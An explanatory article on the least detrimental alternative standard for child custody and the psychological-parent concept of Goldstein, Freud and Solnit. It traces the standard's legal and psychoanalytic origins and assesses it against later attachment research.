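# The least detrimental alternative standard and the psychological parent

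## What problem was the standard meant to solve?

The least detrimental alternative is a standard for courts deciding where a child should live. The lawyer Joseph Goldstein, the psychoanalyst Anna Freud and the child psychiatrist Albert Solnit proposed it in their 1973 book, *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child*. American courts deciding custody after a divorce applied, or said they applied, the best interests standard, under which the decision should be whatever best serves the child's interests. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit thought courts could not do what this standard required. They wanted judges to compare the placements actually available to the child and choose the least harmful.

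### How a child comes before a court

Parents ordinarily decide where their children live. If they divorce and cannot agree, a court awards custody to one parent or to both jointly. Custody is the right to have the child at home and to make the daily decisions. A parent without custody usually gets visitation, the right to see the child at set times.

When a child protection agency believes that neglect or abuse has put a child in danger, it can ask a court to order the child's removal from the home. Some parents hand their children over themselves during a crisis, such as an illness. In both situations the agency often places the child in foster care, with a family that it recruits, pays and supervises. *Legal Approaches to Foster Care*, Joan Christos's account of the New York system in the 1970s, describes the awkward position of the foster parents. They signed a contract that dealt mostly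 with money and legal duties, and they raised the child day by day, but the agency could take the child away again.

Agencies presented foster care as a temporary service that would last until the parents could cope. If the parents never can, a court can terminate their parental rights, which permanently ends the legal tie between parent and child. Another family can then adopt the child.

Some disputes involve a stepparent or another caregiver rather than a divorcing couple or an agency. *Assessing the Impact of Goldstein, Freud, and Solnit's Proposals* (Taub, 1984) lists fathers who sued stepfathers for the return of their children and stepmothers who claimed custody after a divorce. In one California case, the court thought the mother was unstable, so it gave custody to her sister's friend, who had looked after the child for two years.

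### Parens patriae, best interests and the blood tie

A court can overrule a parent only if it has authority of its own over the child. In English and American law, that authority rests on parens patriae, Latin for "parent of the country". *English Child Custody Law, 1660-1839* (Abramowicz, 1999) describes the old English doctrine behind it, under which the king, as father of the nation, had the power to protect people who could not protect themselves, including children.

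For a long time this power hardly applied to fathers. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote of "the empire of the father", under which a mother was entitled to respect but not to power. Abramowicz argues that fathers' authority began to weaken because of a 1660 statute that seemed to benefit them by letting them appoint guardians for their children by will. The Court of Chancery, which exercised the king's protective power, began supervising those guardians, and from the middle of the eighteenth century its judges reasoned by analogy that they could supervise fathers too.

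Which court heard a case mattered a good deal. In 1804 a mother, Mrs de Manneville, tried to recover an infant who, she said, had been taken from her by force by the father. The Court of King's Bench returned the child to him because he had the legal right to custody and had not abused that right. When the dispute reached Chancery, the judge said he was not surprised, because King's Bench, unlike Chancery, did not have the authority that the king held as parens patriae.

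American judges inherited the doctrine, and in divorce cases it came to describe the judge's role. Joan Handler, in the N.Y.U. Review of Law and Social Change, quotes the formula that the judge is to take the position of a "wise, affectionate, and careful parent" and provide for the child accordingly. In principle, custody then goes to the parent whose care would better foster the child's welfare.

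The law has never defined what the careful parent should look for. Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Determining the Best Interests of the Child* (2024), a US government guide to state law, lists factors including a parent's capacity to provide adequate care, the child's ties to siblings and other relatives, and the child's own wishes. The Information Gateway also acknowledges that "best interests of the child" has no standard definition. A judge using such a list has to weigh factors that can't be measured on the same scale and then predict how the child will fare growing up. Two conscientious judges could easily reach different answers on the same facts.

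The best interests standard also did not govern every case. Taub surveyed the law in 1984 and found that the standard applied to all custody disputes between spouses and, in many states, to disputes between a parent and an outsider, but that only a few states included it in their rules for ending parental rights. Where it did not apply, the parent's claim came first. Skolnick, in the encyclopedia entry *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child*, describes a traditional presumption in favour of biological parents, so strong in many states that only abandonment or a finding of unfitness defeats it.

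In *Interview with Joseph Goldstein* (1984), Goldstein suggested that this presumption began with early common law judges, who valued the blood tie because they expected blood relatives to provide affection and steady care. He said they favoured the father at first because he had the means, and that later judges kept the preference but forgot the reason for it. The English record only partly supports his account. Abramowicz finds eighteenth-century judges who treated fatherhood as a trust, which a man held for the child's benefit. But in 1804 King's Bench gave a father custody because he had a legal right to it, without considering who had been caring for the child.

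### The authors and the wartime nurseries

All three authors worked, or came to work, where law and psychiatry overlap. Goldstein took his law degree at Yale in 1952 and joined its law faculty in 1956. His *Curriculum Vitae* shows that he also completed a course at a psychoanalytic institute in 1968. Solnit had planned to become a paediatrician. According to his Los Angeles Times obituary, *Albert Solnit, 82; Yale Child Psychiatrist, Advocate*, he became interested in psychiatry through his service in the Air Force, which sent him to Germany to treat servicemen's families. He directed the Yale Child Study Center from 1966 to 1983.

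Anna Freud, the youngest child of Sigmund Freud, had specialised in the psychoanalysis of children in Vienna. The family fled to London after the Nazis invaded Austria. During the Blitz, she and her friend Dorothy Burlingham ran residential nurseries in Hampstead. The British Psychoanalytical Society's *Anna Freud and Dorothy Burlingham open the Children's Rest Centre in London* dates the opening to 3 May 1941, while the Boston Psychoanalytic Society and Institute says the nurseries were founded in 1940 and cared for more than 80 children. Some children had a single parent, some were evacuees and some had no other family.

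The staff worked to maintain the children's ties to their parents. Goldstein recalled in his interview that the nursery never changed a child's hairstyle and encouraged the parents who stayed in London not to change theirs, so that parent and child would recognise each other at once on visits.

In *Infants Without Families*, Freud and Burlingham (1944) reported that children who had spent their whole lives in institutions looked well. They were properly fed and decently dressed and had good table manners, but their character had often developed little better than that of destitute or neglected children. Some would run up to strangers to show off their shoes. A boy named Paul, who arrived at two with no home and no tie to anyone, greeted friends and strangers alike with an empty smile and his only word, "hello". At three he was still holding out buttons and little sticks to whoever came by,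 and Freud and Burlingham thought he cared nothing for the objects and wanted only the attention. They also watched the children turn the nursery's adults into substitute parents, and concluded that small children look for someone to whom they can direct the feelings they would normally direct to a mother or father.

The University of Oregon's *Anna Freud (1895-1982)*, part of a history of adoption, treats this work as the root of her later influence on child placement. A nursery could feed, wash and dress a child and still leave out what mattered most, which suggests that a court should pay attention to who cares for the child and much less to the quality of the house. But the observations are limited evidence for this. The children had lived through bombing, and in many cases through loss and institutional care as well, so nobody could say which of these had done the damage. A judge choosing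 between two families also faces a different question from whether a family is better than an institution.

### From a teaching post to a series of books

The collaboration began late in 1961, when the dean of Yale Law School paid Anna Freud a social call in London and invited her to join the faculty, as Goldstein recalled in *Anna Freud* (1982), a memorial address. She warned the dean that her only law degree was honorary. When Goldstein later asked why she had accepted, she said her father had wished as a young man to study law and had always hoped to bring psychoanalysis and law together. She came for a month at a time and taught family law, among other subjects, at twice the normal load.

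Yale proposed that Anna Freud help draft a model code of procedure for placing children in the spring of 1968. The code grew into a book, and its three authors met more than a dozen times between 1969 and 1973, for almost a week each time. They found that writing chapters separately did not work, and by the end they had argued over nearly every word.

Goldstein first published a preliminary paper alone, *Finding the Least Detrimental Alternative* (1972), in a psychoanalytic yearbook. *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child* (1973), which he wrote with Freud and Solnit, dealt with how to choose a placement once a child's case is before a court. Their second book, *Before the Best Interests of the Child* (1979), took up the prior question of when the state may interfere in a family at all.

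The third, *In the Best Interests of the Child*, appeared in 1986. Freud had worked on it until her death in 1982, and Sonja Goldstein had joined as a fourth author. The book concerns the lawyers, social workers and psychologists who help place children. Joseph Goldstein said in his interview that he wanted to help them recognise the limits of their knowledge, so that an expert witness under cross-examination would say "I don't know" when that was true.

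A combined edition came out in 1996 as *The Best Interests of the Child: The Least Detrimental Alternative*. The title contains both the old phrase and the new one, but the old one has been more successful. Hansen and Ainsworth (2009) write that since 1973 "the best interests of the child" has acquired "biblical standing" and entered child protection laws around the world.

### What was wrong with looking for the best

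Goldstein, Freud and Solnit first objected that the word "best" misdescribes the situation. By the time a judge has to place a child, the parents have separated, or someone has hurt, neglected or abandoned the child. "There is nothing best once you begin to break up the natural family," Goldstein said in his interview. He gave the example of a state that wrongly removes a child whose parents were merely poor, and doesn't correct the mistake until years later, when the child has come to regard the foster parents as home. Sending the child back would repair the wrong to the parents but break the child's closest ties a second time, while leaving the child in place would let the wrong stand. Goldstein would have left the child there and let the parents sue the state for money, though he did not pretend that this was a good outcome.

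A second complaint was that courts put the adults' interests ahead of the child's. In *Psychological Dimensions in Child Placement Conflicts*, a 1983 conference talk, Solnit said that adults sympathise more easily with other adults, so courts gradually turn to working out what is fair between the two sides before addressing the child's needs. Goldstein remembered Freud saying that a court should award the parent to the child and not the other way around. The law professor Peter Strauss and his co-author Joanna Strauss agreed with much of this. Their review of *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child* called the standard a false promise and "camouflage" for rules that mostly served the competing adults. Neither Solnit's talk nor the abstract of the Strausses' review includes a count of cases, so the charge rests on professional experience. It is at least plausible, since the adults have the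 lawyers and the child often cannot speak.

Christos collects figures on the third complaint, that courts and agencies kept children waiting. In 1959 Henry Maas and Richard Engler published a study of nine American communities and projected that more than half of the children then in care would spend a major part of their childhood there. David Fanshel of Columbia University followed 624 children who entered foster care in New York City in 1966 and stayed at least 90 days. Five years later 36 percent were still in care, and only 4.6 percent had gone to adoptive homes. The discharge rate was 25 percent in the first year, 13 percent in the second and below 10 percent in each year after that.

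That decline means that a child who had not left early was likely to stay in foster care, under an arrangement that everyone still treated as temporary. It does not prove that waiting itself kept children from going home, since the families whose problems were easiest to solve would have recovered first. Many children also moved from one foster home to another. Nearly 46 percent of those still in care at the end of Fanshel's study had lived in three or more placements. Goldstein thought that agencies made some of these moves on purpose, to protect the chance of a return to the biological parents. Christos mentions a case that fits this view, in which an agency ended a placement because the bond between foster parent and child had grown "excessively" strong, and the court upheld the agency's decision.

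A doubt about parens patriae itself lay behind all this. Solnit, quoting the second book, called the state "too crude an instrument" to stand in for parents. His example was the Connecticut official who was then legal guardian of more than 3,000 children. However warm-hearted he was, the official could not supervise each child's care, and the social workers under him might each have more than 25 foster children.

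Goldstein, Freud and Solnit argued that a court placing a child should choose the available placement likely to do that child the least harm. In most cases this means keeping the child with the psychological parent, the adult who meets the child's emotional needs through continuing daily care, whether or not they are related by blood. They also argued that the state should stay out of families unless it has a grave reason to intervene. Once it intervenes, it should decide quickly, by the child's sense of time, and then leave the family alone.

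## Who is a child's psychological parent?

Goldstein, Freud and Solnit (1973) defined the psychological parent as the person who meets a child's psychological needs from day to day through "interaction, companionship, interplay, and mutuality". Alstott, Dailey and NeJaime adopted the same definition in *Psychological Parenthood* (2022), which proposes a reform of American family law. A biological parent usually holds the role, but only because biological parents are usually the ones who care for the child.

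*Child Custody Disputes and the Beyond the Best Interests Paradigm* (Batt, 1992) quotes Goldstein's explanation of the term from his testimony for a father in a custody case. Goldstein said the psychological parent has taken on responsibility for the child's daily care, though not "minute-by-minute", and is someone the child can turn to in times of need and frustration. This person is a source of control as well as affection, whereas an uncle who brings presents every Sunday provides only affection.

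Alstott and colleagues point out that "psychological parent" is a legal term. Psychologists speak of attachment figures, and they can describe a child's attachments without deciding where the child should live. A court that names a psychological parent usually does so to protect that relationship against someone else's claim.

### How the tie forms

A newborn cannot survive alone, so a child's tie to an adult begins with bodily care. In *The Psychological Parent-Child Relationship*, a passage from their 1973 book, Goldstein, Freud and Solnit argue that how adults give this care matters from the start. An infant whom staff feed and wash by impersonal routine may stay absorbed in its own body and take little interest in anything else. If the adult is emotionally involved, the two begin to respond to each other during feeding and washing, and the infant becomes interested in another person for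 the first time. The children of the Hampstead nurseries who had grown up in institutions, well fed but deprived of attention, fit this account and probably inspired part of it.

The child then begins to want affection, company and what the three authors called "stimulating intimacy", as well as food and comfort. When an adult reliably meets these demands, the tie between them becomes firm, and the child's intellectual and social development benefits. But the tie stays fragile for some years. If the parent figure changes, the child may regress in everything at once, from affection to recently learned skills.

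Two later developments make the child less vulnerable. First, the child forms inner images of the parents that last while the parents are out of sight. Solnit called this ability object constancy, a psychoanalytic term, and added that the image must also survive times when the parent is frustrating or disappointing. A girl who has it can be furious with her mother at breakfast and still count on her at bedtime. The child then identifies with the parents, adopting their attitudes as his or her own, and so provides some of the stability that they used to supply.

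A child's relationship with a psychological parent need not be harmonious. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit expected love and hostility on both sides, and a struggle in adolescence that could be constructive. So a judge who hears that a twelve-year-old constantly fights with her mother learns little about whether the mother is her psychological parent.

The adult has needs in this relationship too. In Solnit's account, parents at first give the baby more than it can return, and they accept this because they expect satisfaction later. He divided their work into nurture, such as feeding and soothing, and advocacy, which meant protecting the child from outside dangers and representing the child in the wider community. He wanted the law to protect parents from intrusion in both roles. An adult whom an agency can overrule at any time cannot easily protect a child from outsiders.

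### Absent, unfit and willing adults

An absent adult cannot be a child's psychological parent because the bond grows out of daily contact. A father who has never lived with his daughter may love her, support her and have every legal right to her, but he has not been the one who comforted her when she cried. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit wrote that any caring adult could become the psychological parent, but never "an absent, inactive adult".

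A parent who leaves after the tie has formed is in a different position, since the child may already have a mental image of that parent. Much then depends on the child's age. Goldstein said an infant cannot know that a placement is temporary, while an older child may understand this and hope to go home. For a three-year-old in short-term foster care, he wanted a foster home near the parents, with the child's own toys or crib, and foster parents who sang the child's usual bedtime songs.

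An unfit parent can be a psychological parent, because the term refers only to the child's attachment. The three authors wrote that children can be deeply attached to parents with unstable or impoverished personalities, and can progress emotionally within the relationship. An admirable adult to whom the child has no tie offers no assurance of such progress. They also warned that a child who identifies with a parent may adopt harmful attitudes. In extreme cases they thought the state had to step in, though breaking the tie would be extremely painful for the child whether or not the parent was fit. Research cited by Davis (1996) in *The Good Mother* supports their basic observation, finding that abused and neglected children stay strongly, if anxiously, attached to their original carers. Identifying the psychological parent therefore helps a court understand what the child would lose by being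 removed, but it does not prove that the child should stay.

The theory also requires an adult who wants the child. Solnit said that a newborn needs someone, not necessarily a blood relative, who wants her permanently and will protect her from her own helplessness. Suing for custody does not prove that a parent wants the child in this way, since a parent may sue out of pride or to hurt a former spouse. Wanting the child matters most when nobody yet has a tie to her, as when a mother gives up a newborn. The 1973 standard covers such cases because it calls for an adult who "is or will become" the psychological parent.

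### Love as a limited supply

Waters and Noyes (1984), in *Psychological Parenting vs. Attachment Theory*, trace this account to Sigmund Freud's theory of libido, a fixed amount of mental energy that each person can invest in others. On this theory, an infant invests libido in the mother because she keeps relieving hunger and other discomforts. Since the amount is fixed, an infant who depends on the mother for nearly everything has little left to invest in anyone else. People do not withdraw this investment willingly, and losing the person who received it is intensely painful.

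Waters and Noyes trace three premises in the 1973 and 1979 books to this theory. The first is that young children have a limited ability to maintain more than one important relationship at a time. The second is that separation from the psychological parent is harmful in itself, apart from its circumstances. The third is that this harm can be profound and last into adulthood, because a young child has few ways to cope and may guard against another loss by holding back from later attachments.

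Goldstein, Freud and Solnit described this harm age by age. In a passage reproduced by Advokids, an organisation concerned with foster children, they wrote that infants and young children who lose a parent will be less trusting in their next attachments, and that repeated losses make attachments shallow and indiscriminate. Children under five may lose recent achievements such as speech and toilet training. School-age children who feel abandoned stop identifying with their parents, which they thought damaged the conscience and led to antisocial or criminal behaviour. Adolescents need to be the ones who pull away. Some of these claims had thin support: Davis notes that, for the one about school-age children, they cited the life history of one condemned murderer, taken from a judicial opinion.

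### Bowlby's alternative

The British psychoanalyst John Bowlby worked on the same problem and drew on some of the same observations, including those from Anna Freud and Dorothy Burlingham's nurseries. He agreed with Sigmund Freud that the first relationship matters greatly, but he explained it through evolution instead of mental energy. Fear of the dark and of separation would once have kept an infant close to an adult when predators were about. Bowlby therefore treated attachment as a need of its own, not as a by-product of feeding. In his view, the infant uses the carer as a secure base, exploring when the surroundings are familiar and returning when tired, ill or frightened.

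Davis groups Goldstein, Freud and Solnit with Sigmund Freud rather than Bowlby, because in their account the mother is mainly a steady source of gratification. She concedes that they also mentioned the child's demands for affection and companionship. They thus agreed with Bowlby that children need company and affection, but thought this need developed out of bodily care.

Bowlby's early view of the number of attachments was fairly close to that of Goldstein, Freud and Solnit. He accepted that children form several bonds, but thought they had a strong bias towards one person, usually the mother, of whom they became possessive. Later researchers largely abandoned this idea, known as monotropy, after finding that several attachments were normal. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit were confident enough of a close link between separation and later personality disturbance to base rules for courts on it,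 but Bowlby was much more cautious. He wrote that most children who had been through such separations recovered, or at least appeared to, and that doubts about the link were legitimate until there was much more evidence.

Waters and Noyes worry that courts following the recommendations will often make the right decision for the wrong reasons, though they do not call the recommendations themselves wrong. The reasons matter in harder cases. If love is a fixed quantity, a child who divides her time between two homes has less love for the adults in each, and a gradual handover from one carer to another leaves her torn between them. If she can use more than one adult as a secure base, both arrangements may work. Waters and Noyes think the psychoanalytic starting point led Goldstein, Freud and Solnit to underrate these arrangements.

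### From judging each case to counting months

In 1973 the three authors expected courts to work out case by case who the psychological parent was. They distrusted most predictions about children, but thought a court could tell which adult already had a continuing, affectionate tie to the child. They said the court should prefer that adult even to someone with more potential as a parent. *Parents' Rights and Juvenile Court Jurisdiction* (1981), a review of their second book, quotes their earlier refusal to set "a rigid statutory timetable" for when a temporary carer becomes a parent. They had written that the process was too complex and varied too much from child to child.

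An Iowa case, which Batt examines at length, illustrates what such a judgment involves. Mark Painter's mother and sister died in a car accident in 1962. His father Harold, who was severely depressed, placed him with people outside the family and then sent him to his maternal grandparents, the Bannisters. When Harold remarried and asked for Mark back, they refused. A child psychologist testified that the grandfather had become Mark's "father figure" and that moving the boy would very probably make him antisocial. The psychologist had not examined Harold. In 1966 the Iowa Supreme Court gave his warning great weight and left Mark, then seven, with his grandparents, a decision that Goldstein later approved. Three years later Mark visited his father in California, where Harold obtained a custody order that the grandparents did not oppose. The psychologist may still have been right about the tie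 in 1966, but the decision depended heavily on one expert's reading of it.

In the second book, Goldstein, Freud and Solnit replaced this inquiry with fixed periods. An adult who had cared for a child continuously for long enough became a "longtime caretaker", whom the law would presume to be the psychological parent. Taub and the law professor Michael Wald cite the same page for the periods but report them differently. Both give one year for a child under three. Taub gives two years for a child aged three to five, while Wald (1980), in *Thinking About Public Policy Toward Abuse and Neglect of Children*, gives two years for any child over three at the time of placement. Wald adds that older children who had lived with their parents for a lengthy period before placement would get a special hearing. The two accounts are compatible if those hearings are for children from about age five. Goldstein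 confirmed the exception for older children in his interview but did not mention an age.

Taub notes that the relevant period is the child's time with the same caretaker, not her time away from her parents. A child who spends two years in four foster homes may have no longtime caretaker, even though she has been away from her parents as long as a child who spends two years in one home.

Goldstein explained the change by saying that many child welfare workers were ill-equipped and overworked, so giving them free discretion would cause more harm than giving them guidelines by age. Wald finds that throughout the 1979 book, Goldstein and his coauthors likewise wanted laws to assume that the system would operate at its worst. Goldstein also said that they had deliberately made the periods longer than a child would need to lose an old tie or form a new one. They did so because they wanted to protect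 parents, particularly those the law already put at a disadvantage, and because they knew that a child's sense of time could not be measured exactly. They would have preferred to err on the side of the child's interests.

In his review of *Before the Best Interests of the Child*, Besharov (1981) objects that the passage of time may not create a family tie. Under the book's model code, parents would lose their rights automatically once a carer qualified. Besharov wanted at least a presumption that parents could rebut with evidence. He cites a New York girl who had spent twelve years in foster care. Her mother had visited regularly, and the court found that the visits had preserved their tie.

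Longer periods do not fully answer this objection. They make it more likely that a child has become attached to the new carer, but the child may also have kept the older tie. The exception for older children would probably not have helped this girl either, since she must have entered care very young. Fixed periods protect families from careless or prejudiced assessments, which Goldstein had good reason to fear, but a court may then have to ignore good evidence about the child in front of it.

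### One person or several?

Critics often took the theory to mean that a child has only one psychological parent. Goldstein called this a "misperception" in 1984. He said he and his co-authors preferred a child to grow up in a family, whether extended or limited to one or two parents, and that aunts, neighbours or nannies might share in the care. The state had to identify at least one person responsible for that care.

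Some of the 1973 wording supports the critics. Davis quotes a statement that "any change in routine" harms an infant, even if only the mother and a baby-sitter share the care, and she infers that the ideal parent must be an "omnipresent mother". The three authors also equated the psychological parent with "a specific adult". Goldstein's testimony that care need not be minute by minute is hard to reconcile with the remark about the baby-sitter.

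But several passages in the books rule out a strict limit of one psychological parent per child. The 1973 standard calls for a relationship with "at least one adult". Goldstein, Freud and Solnit wrote that children have difficulty with "two psychological parents who are not in positive contact with each other", which assumes that a child can have two. They also discussed divorces in which a court must choose between two equally suitable psychological parents. Wald reports that in the second book they would have let parents agree on joint custody without court review.

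A child can have more than one psychological parent, and the theory accepts this as long as the adults cooperate. But the 1973 book holds that children cannot maintain positive ties with several people who are unrelated or hostile to one another. For two equally suitable parents in a contested divorce, it recommends a quick, final award to either one. Goldstein's 1984 answer was accurate about who may help raise a child, but it did not address this choice, which legally protects the child's relationship with only one of the two psychological parents. Alstott and colleagues disagree with the 1973 book here and want the law to put the protection of every such tie first, however many psychological parents a child has.

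## What does research on attachment say about separation and continuity?

Whether the law should protect one tie or several depends partly on how children's attachments work. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit took three testable premises from psychoanalysis. Later research has gone against the claim that a child has a single dominant tie, complicated the claim that separation is harmful in itself, and made the claim of lasting harm look too strong. But it still supports much of their practical advice, which was to leave a child with adults who already provide adequate care.

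### One dominant tie

The early studies could hardly have found that children form several attachments because, as Davis notes, they concentrated on separation from the mother and paid little or no attention to fathers, siblings or other carers. The children observed included those in the Hampstead nurseries and, in the 1950s and 1960s, English children in residential care because their mothers were in hospital or homeless. A boy who cries for his mother in such a place is clearly attached to her, but no one can tell from his crying how he feels about his father.

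Psychologists assess an infant's attachment to a parent or other carer with the Strange Situation, a standard test devised by Mary Ainsworth. The infant meets a stranger in an unfamiliar room and goes through two brief separations from the carer. Trained observers pay most attention to the reunions. Secure children seek comfort, calm down and go back to playing. Avoidant children turn away from the carer, while resistant children want contact but are angry and hard to soothe. Disorganised children show contradictory or fearful behaviour, such as freezing. Groh, Patrick and Liu, in *Attachment in Family Relationships*, put the worldwide shares at 51.6 percent secure, 14.7 percent avoidant, 10.2 percent resistant and 23.5 percent disorganised. Almost half of infants are therefore not securely attached, so an insecure attachment can't by itself be a sign that a home has failed.

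With this test, psychologists found that infants could be securely attached to fathers and other carers as well as to mothers. In one East African community that Davis cites, infants were securely attached to their mothers and to other carers at rates comparable to the American rates for mothers. Children's reactions to everyday separations also varied with who normally looked after them. Across five cultures, infants began to protest at about age one when their mothers left. American and Botswanan children whose mothers did nearly all the caring still became distressed after thirty months, but the distress faded sooner among the Kipsigis of western Kenya, where siblings and others shared the care.

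Davis argued from this evidence in 1996 that a child's security comes from a network of familiar people, because a child with only one attachment figure has nobody to turn to when that person leaves. She objected that Goldstein, Freud and Solnit gave too little weight to any bond except the child's most intense current one, and that they were willing to cut off older ties if the adults did not get on.

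Many foster children have two families, so studies of them can show whether a child can be attached to both. Davis cites a study of long-term foster care by John Poulin, who found that 74 percent of the children identified strongly with the foster family and 60 percent had kept an emotional attachment to the family of origin. Since these figures total 134 percent, at least 34 percent of the children had both ties. David Fanshel and Eugene Shinn had earlier found that most foster children were attached to both families. In a 1992 study, Robert Marcus found that children had more positive attachments to their foster parents than to either biological parent, but that their most intense feelings, good or bad, were about the biological mother.

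These studies are good evidence that children's older ties survive, but weaker evidence that children benefit when adults maintain those ties. Davis found no recent study of how foster children fared after a court ended the legal ties to their parents. To show what might be at stake, she retells a case published by the therapist Rita Eagle, about a boy who spent most of his childhood in care. His mother had given him a toy spaceship, and he repeatedly drew spaceships. When Eagle suggested an airplane, he replied that airplanes run out of fuel and crash, while spaceships stay in orbit. Eagle thought the airplanes represented his real mother and foster mothers, and the spaceship represented the mother he imagined returning to. He had never been able to discuss his feelings about the homes he had left. Davis concedes that case studies are inconclusive, but she uses this one to argue for visits,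 shared guardianship and adoptions in which the child stays in touch with birth relatives.

Most attachment researchers now share her view of the network. *Attachment Goes to Court* (Forslund, Granqvist and colleagues, 2021), a consensus statement by seventy researchers and practitioners, says that a network of attachments generally protects children and that Bowlby himself gave up the idea that one primary relationship has special importance. It also says that children cannot form countless equally significant attachments, though nobody has worked out where the limit lies. The signatories disagree about whether the most familiar carer may matter more as a source of comfort for infants and toddlers. Research is too scarce to settle this, so a weaker version of the 1973 claim may turn out to be right for very young children.

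Pooled studies let researchers compare mothers and fathers. Groh and colleagues report the strength of each association as a correlation, which is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. They treat .10 as small, .20 as medium and .30 as large.

| Later outcome | Secure attachment to mother | Secure attachment to father |
|---|---|---|
| Better social competence | .19 | .14 |
| Fewer outward problems, such as aggression | .15 | .18 |
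| Fewer inward problems, such as anxiety | .08 | .09 |

The association was clearly stronger with mothers only for social competence. Another pooled analysis, by Or Dagan and others, used the few studies that had measured children's attachments to both parents. Children with an insecure attachment to one or both parents had more inward problems, regardless of which parent it was. Children had more outward problems if both attachments were disorganised, but not if only one was. A better relationship with one parent may therefore make up for a bad one with the other in some respects but not in others. Groh and colleagues advise caution because only a small minority of studies include fathers.

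In *Practitioner Review* (2026), Opie, Waters and colleagues concluded that attachment to the mother is not in itself more important for a child's development than attachment to the father. One of the review's 47 authors, Everett Waters, had criticised the single-tie view with Donna Noyes in 1984.

Nobody can reliably rank a child's attachments, which is a practical problem for courts. Waters and Noyes estimated that it takes nine to twelve hours of observation, at home and elsewhere, to judge whether a young child is attached to a particular person at all, and they considered the answer highly subjective even then. For children past infancy, they knew of no way to tell which of two attachments was stronger. They thought a child would invariably be attached to both parents unless there had been abuse or gross neglect, and wrote, "Neither is the psychological parent." A judge can still rule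 out a parent who has hardly met the child, but when both parents have been involved, the question of which one is the psychological parent may have no answer.

### Separation as the cause of harm

In 1973 Goldstein, Freud and Solnit supported their claims about separation with studies published between 1943 and 1962. The subjects were children who had lost their parents or spent long periods away from them. Many of these studies linked early separation with later crime, personality disorders, cognitive difficulties and depression.

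Researchers can't randomly assign children to be separated from their parents, so they had to study children already in orphanages, foster homes and hospitals. As at Hampstead, the separation was only one possible cause of any later problems.

The British psychiatrist Michael Rutter reviewed this research in a 1981 book, which Waters and Noyes use as their main evidence. Rutter distinguished deprivation, in which a child loses an existing bond, from privation, in which the child never has the chance to form one. He found that the effects of losing a bond depended heavily on the circumstances and generally did not last long. Children were less distressed if a familiar person looked after them in familiar surroundings.

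The most serious outcome described in the early literature was "affectionless psychopathy", in which an adult cannot feel guilt or form close relationships. Rutter linked it mainly to privation before the age of three. Long hospital stays or a series of placements could contribute to it, mostly by preventing a child from forming any attachment in those years. They rarely had this result in older children who had already formed normal attachments.

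Rutter compared delinquency after bereavement and after divorce to separate the effect of losing a parent from the effect of the circumstances. Bereaved children were only slightly more likely than the general population to become delinquent if their family had not been in conflict before the death, and changes in how the surviving parent behaved could explain the small increase. If the broken bond were the cause, bereaved children should have been at least as likely to become delinquent as children of divorce, because death separates a child from a parent more completely. The children of divorce had often lived with years of quarrelling, and Rutter concluded that this discord was a major factor in how they fared.

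His distinction also affects what courts can learn from the Hampstead nurseries. Paul, the boy with the empty smile, had suffered privation, whereas most custody disputes concern a child who has at least one bond and may lose it. Paul's history is a better guide to what could happen to a baby who passes through five foster homes before age three.

Goldstein's advice to keep a foster child's surroundings and routines familiar fits Rutter's findings better than Goldstein's theory does. The advice makes sense only if the circumstances of a separation affect how much it harms the child.

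### Institutions and repeated moves

The best evidence on privation comes from institutions. Forslund and colleagues report pooled studies in which fewer than a fifth of institutionalised children had a secure attachment, compared with about half of infants worldwide. More than half had a disorganised attachment, compared with under a quarter worldwide. Developmental and mental health problems often appear even in institutions that, like the Hampstead nurseries, provide good physical care. Forslund and colleagues conclude that almost any family care without abuse or neglect is likely to be better than institutional care.

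How children change after leaving an institution is better evidence of what caused their difficulties than a comparison with other children, because they may already have been in difficulty when they entered. A few children in institutions develop reactive attachment disorder, in which a child who is hurt or frightened does not turn to any adult. According to Forslund and colleagues, the symptoms disappear in the vast majority of these children once they have a stable home where they can become attached to someone. This suggests that the lack of such a person was a large part of the problem, and that many children can recover from a very bad start.

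Repeated changes of foster home may do similar harm. Between a fifth and two thirds of long-term placements end early, depending on the country. Children who have moved several times have markedly more behavioural and emotional problems and do worse on tests of executive functioning, the mental skills used in planning and self-control. Goldstein believed that each move damaged a child's ability to form relationships and feel secure.

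The association does not prove that he was right about the cause. Forslund and colleagues point out that maltreated children may behave in ways that make foster parents less sensitive, which can lead to conflict and the end of the placement. So a child's difficult behavior may lead to more moves, which may then make the behavior worse. Coaching can make foster parents more responsive, but researchers have not yet shown that coaching alone prevents placements from ending. Waters and Noyes thought the evidence was persuasive enough for courts to avoid multiple placements, even though it did not confirm the psychoanalytic account of why they were harmful. That seems fair, because an agency can stop making unnecessary moves without knowing exactly how much of the harm each move causes.

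Forslund and colleagues go further than Rutter in agreeing unanimously that losing an attachment figure, or being permanently separated from one, is in itself a risk to a child's development. But they warn against blaming removal alone for the poor outcomes of children in long-term care, since unstable placements probably account for part of them. None of these findings comes from comparing removed children with similar children who stayed at home, which is the comparison a judge deciding on removal would need.

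### How long the damage lasts

Much of the early evidence for lasting damage came from studies in which researchers asked adolescents or adults who already had problems whether they had lost or been separated from a parent when young. Waters and Noyes point out that this method leaves out everyone who had the same experience and grew up without serious problems. For example, a finding that 40 percent of juvenile thieves had an early separation would not show what percentage of separated children become thieves.

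Such a figure can mislead, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 children in a town become thieves, and that 20 of those 50 had been separated early. If 200 of the town's children had been separated, 10 percent of them became thieves, compared with just under 4 percent of the others. If 400 had been separated, the rate is 5 percent in both groups, and separation has no connection with theft. A researcher who interviewed only the thieves would find in both cases that 40 percent had been separated.

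Better studies follow children as they grow up. The largest that Groh and colleagues describe observed American children with their mothers in early childhood and interviewed 857 of them at 18 about their attachment experiences. The correlation between early security and security at 18 was only .12, so early security accounted for about 1.4 percent of the variation. An earlier pooled estimate of .39 was based on far fewer people. Participants tended to become more secure than their attachment in infancy would have predicted if their parents were sensitive later on, and less secure if their mothers were less sensitive, their fathers were absent or they had more bad experiences.

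Early attachment has some lasting association with how children turn out. In the pooled studies of mothers, the correlations with social competence and behaviour were small, but they were no weaker when researchers measured the outcomes at later ages. If one picked a secure and an insecure child at random, the secure one would be the more socially competent about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Some estimates are larger. *Parent and child gender effects*, a study of children aged two to five, cites pooled analyses that found medium-sized associations between attachment and symptoms of anxiety or depression.

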